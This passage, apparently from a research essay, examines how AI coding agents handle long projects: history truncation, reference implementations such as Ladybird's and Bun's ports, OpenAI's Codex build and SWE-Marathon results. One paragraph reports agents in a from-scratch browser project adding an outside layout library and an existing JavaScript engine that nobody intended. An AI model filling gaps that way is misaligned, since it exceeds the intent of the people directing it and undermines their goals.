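Removing too much of an agent's history can also hurt its performance. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine mostly small or older models on made-up tasks such as keeping track of account balances. With the full history available, doubling the number of steps cut the odds of success by about a third. When the models got only a shortened history and a record of the current state, each doubling halved the odds. SWE-Marathon shows a similar pattern with a scaffold that could summarise earlier work when the history became too long. None of the 71 runs in which it did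 so succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. However, long, difficult runs are more likely to need a summary, so the summaries may not have caused the failures.

These experiments use simple tasks, and most of the models are far behind today's coding agents, so the numbers probably don't carry over to real projects. But the experiments make Cotra's reservation more concrete. A good division gives each agent the information it needs and little else, and someone has to understand the whole project to know what each agent needs.

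### How much depends on an exact specification?

Translating a program into another language is a nearly ideal project to split into smaller tasks. Engineers can use the existing files as a guide to dividing the work, and they can answer nearly every question about what the new program should do by checking what the old one does. They can also run both versions and compare the results. Cotra thought in March that agents already had horizons of over a hundred hours on extremely well-specified tasks like these, when METR's figure for its own, less precisely specified tasks was 12 hours.

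A reference implementation doesn't always remove the need for human direction. Willison (2026) quotes a developer of the Ladybird browser who used agents to translate 25,000 lines of its JavaScript engine to Rust. The new code's output had to match the old code's byte for byte. Even so, the developer chose which parts to translate and in what order, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts. The work took two weeks instead of several months.

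Agents may fill gaps in their instructions in ways nobody intended. Lin wanted a browser written from scratch but never said which outside libraries the agents could use. One agent brought in a finished library for laying out pages. Another added an existing JavaScript engine because the agents writing a new one hadn't finished. These were sensible ways to keep working, but they partly defeated the purpose of writing the browser from scratch.

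Projects without an existing version to work from seem to need much more human time. OpenAI used its Codex agent to build an internal product, starting with no human-written code. After five months, three engineers directing the agent had merged about 1,500 pull requests and had roughly a million lines of code. Bun's port also added about a million lines, but it took one engineer 11 days. OpenAI's project therefore took about 40 times as much engineer time (15 engineer-months against a little over a third of one). The comparison exaggerates how much an existing version helps, because OpenAI began with the older GPT-5 and lines of code are a poor measure of work. But OpenAI's engineers still had months of decisions to make about what the product should be.

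Agents can fail at long tasks even when the specification is exact. Thirteen of SWE-Marathon's 20 tasks ask for a clone or reproduction of existing software, and several of their tests compare the agent's version directly with the original. The best agents had to organise and check the work alone within a few hours, and they still failed most of the benchmark's tasks.

Agents can therefore already do some projects of several work-months if a reference exists, the final tests are available and an engineer supervises. For a new product, someone first has to write the specification, design tests that would catch most mistakes and decide where to divide the work. Errors in the specification affect every piece built from it, and tests based on the same misunderstanding won't find them. How much sooner agents can do such projects by splitting them up depends on when they can do this planning. In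 METR's November tests, none of the models' designs for new evaluations were useful, which gives little reason to expect this immediately.
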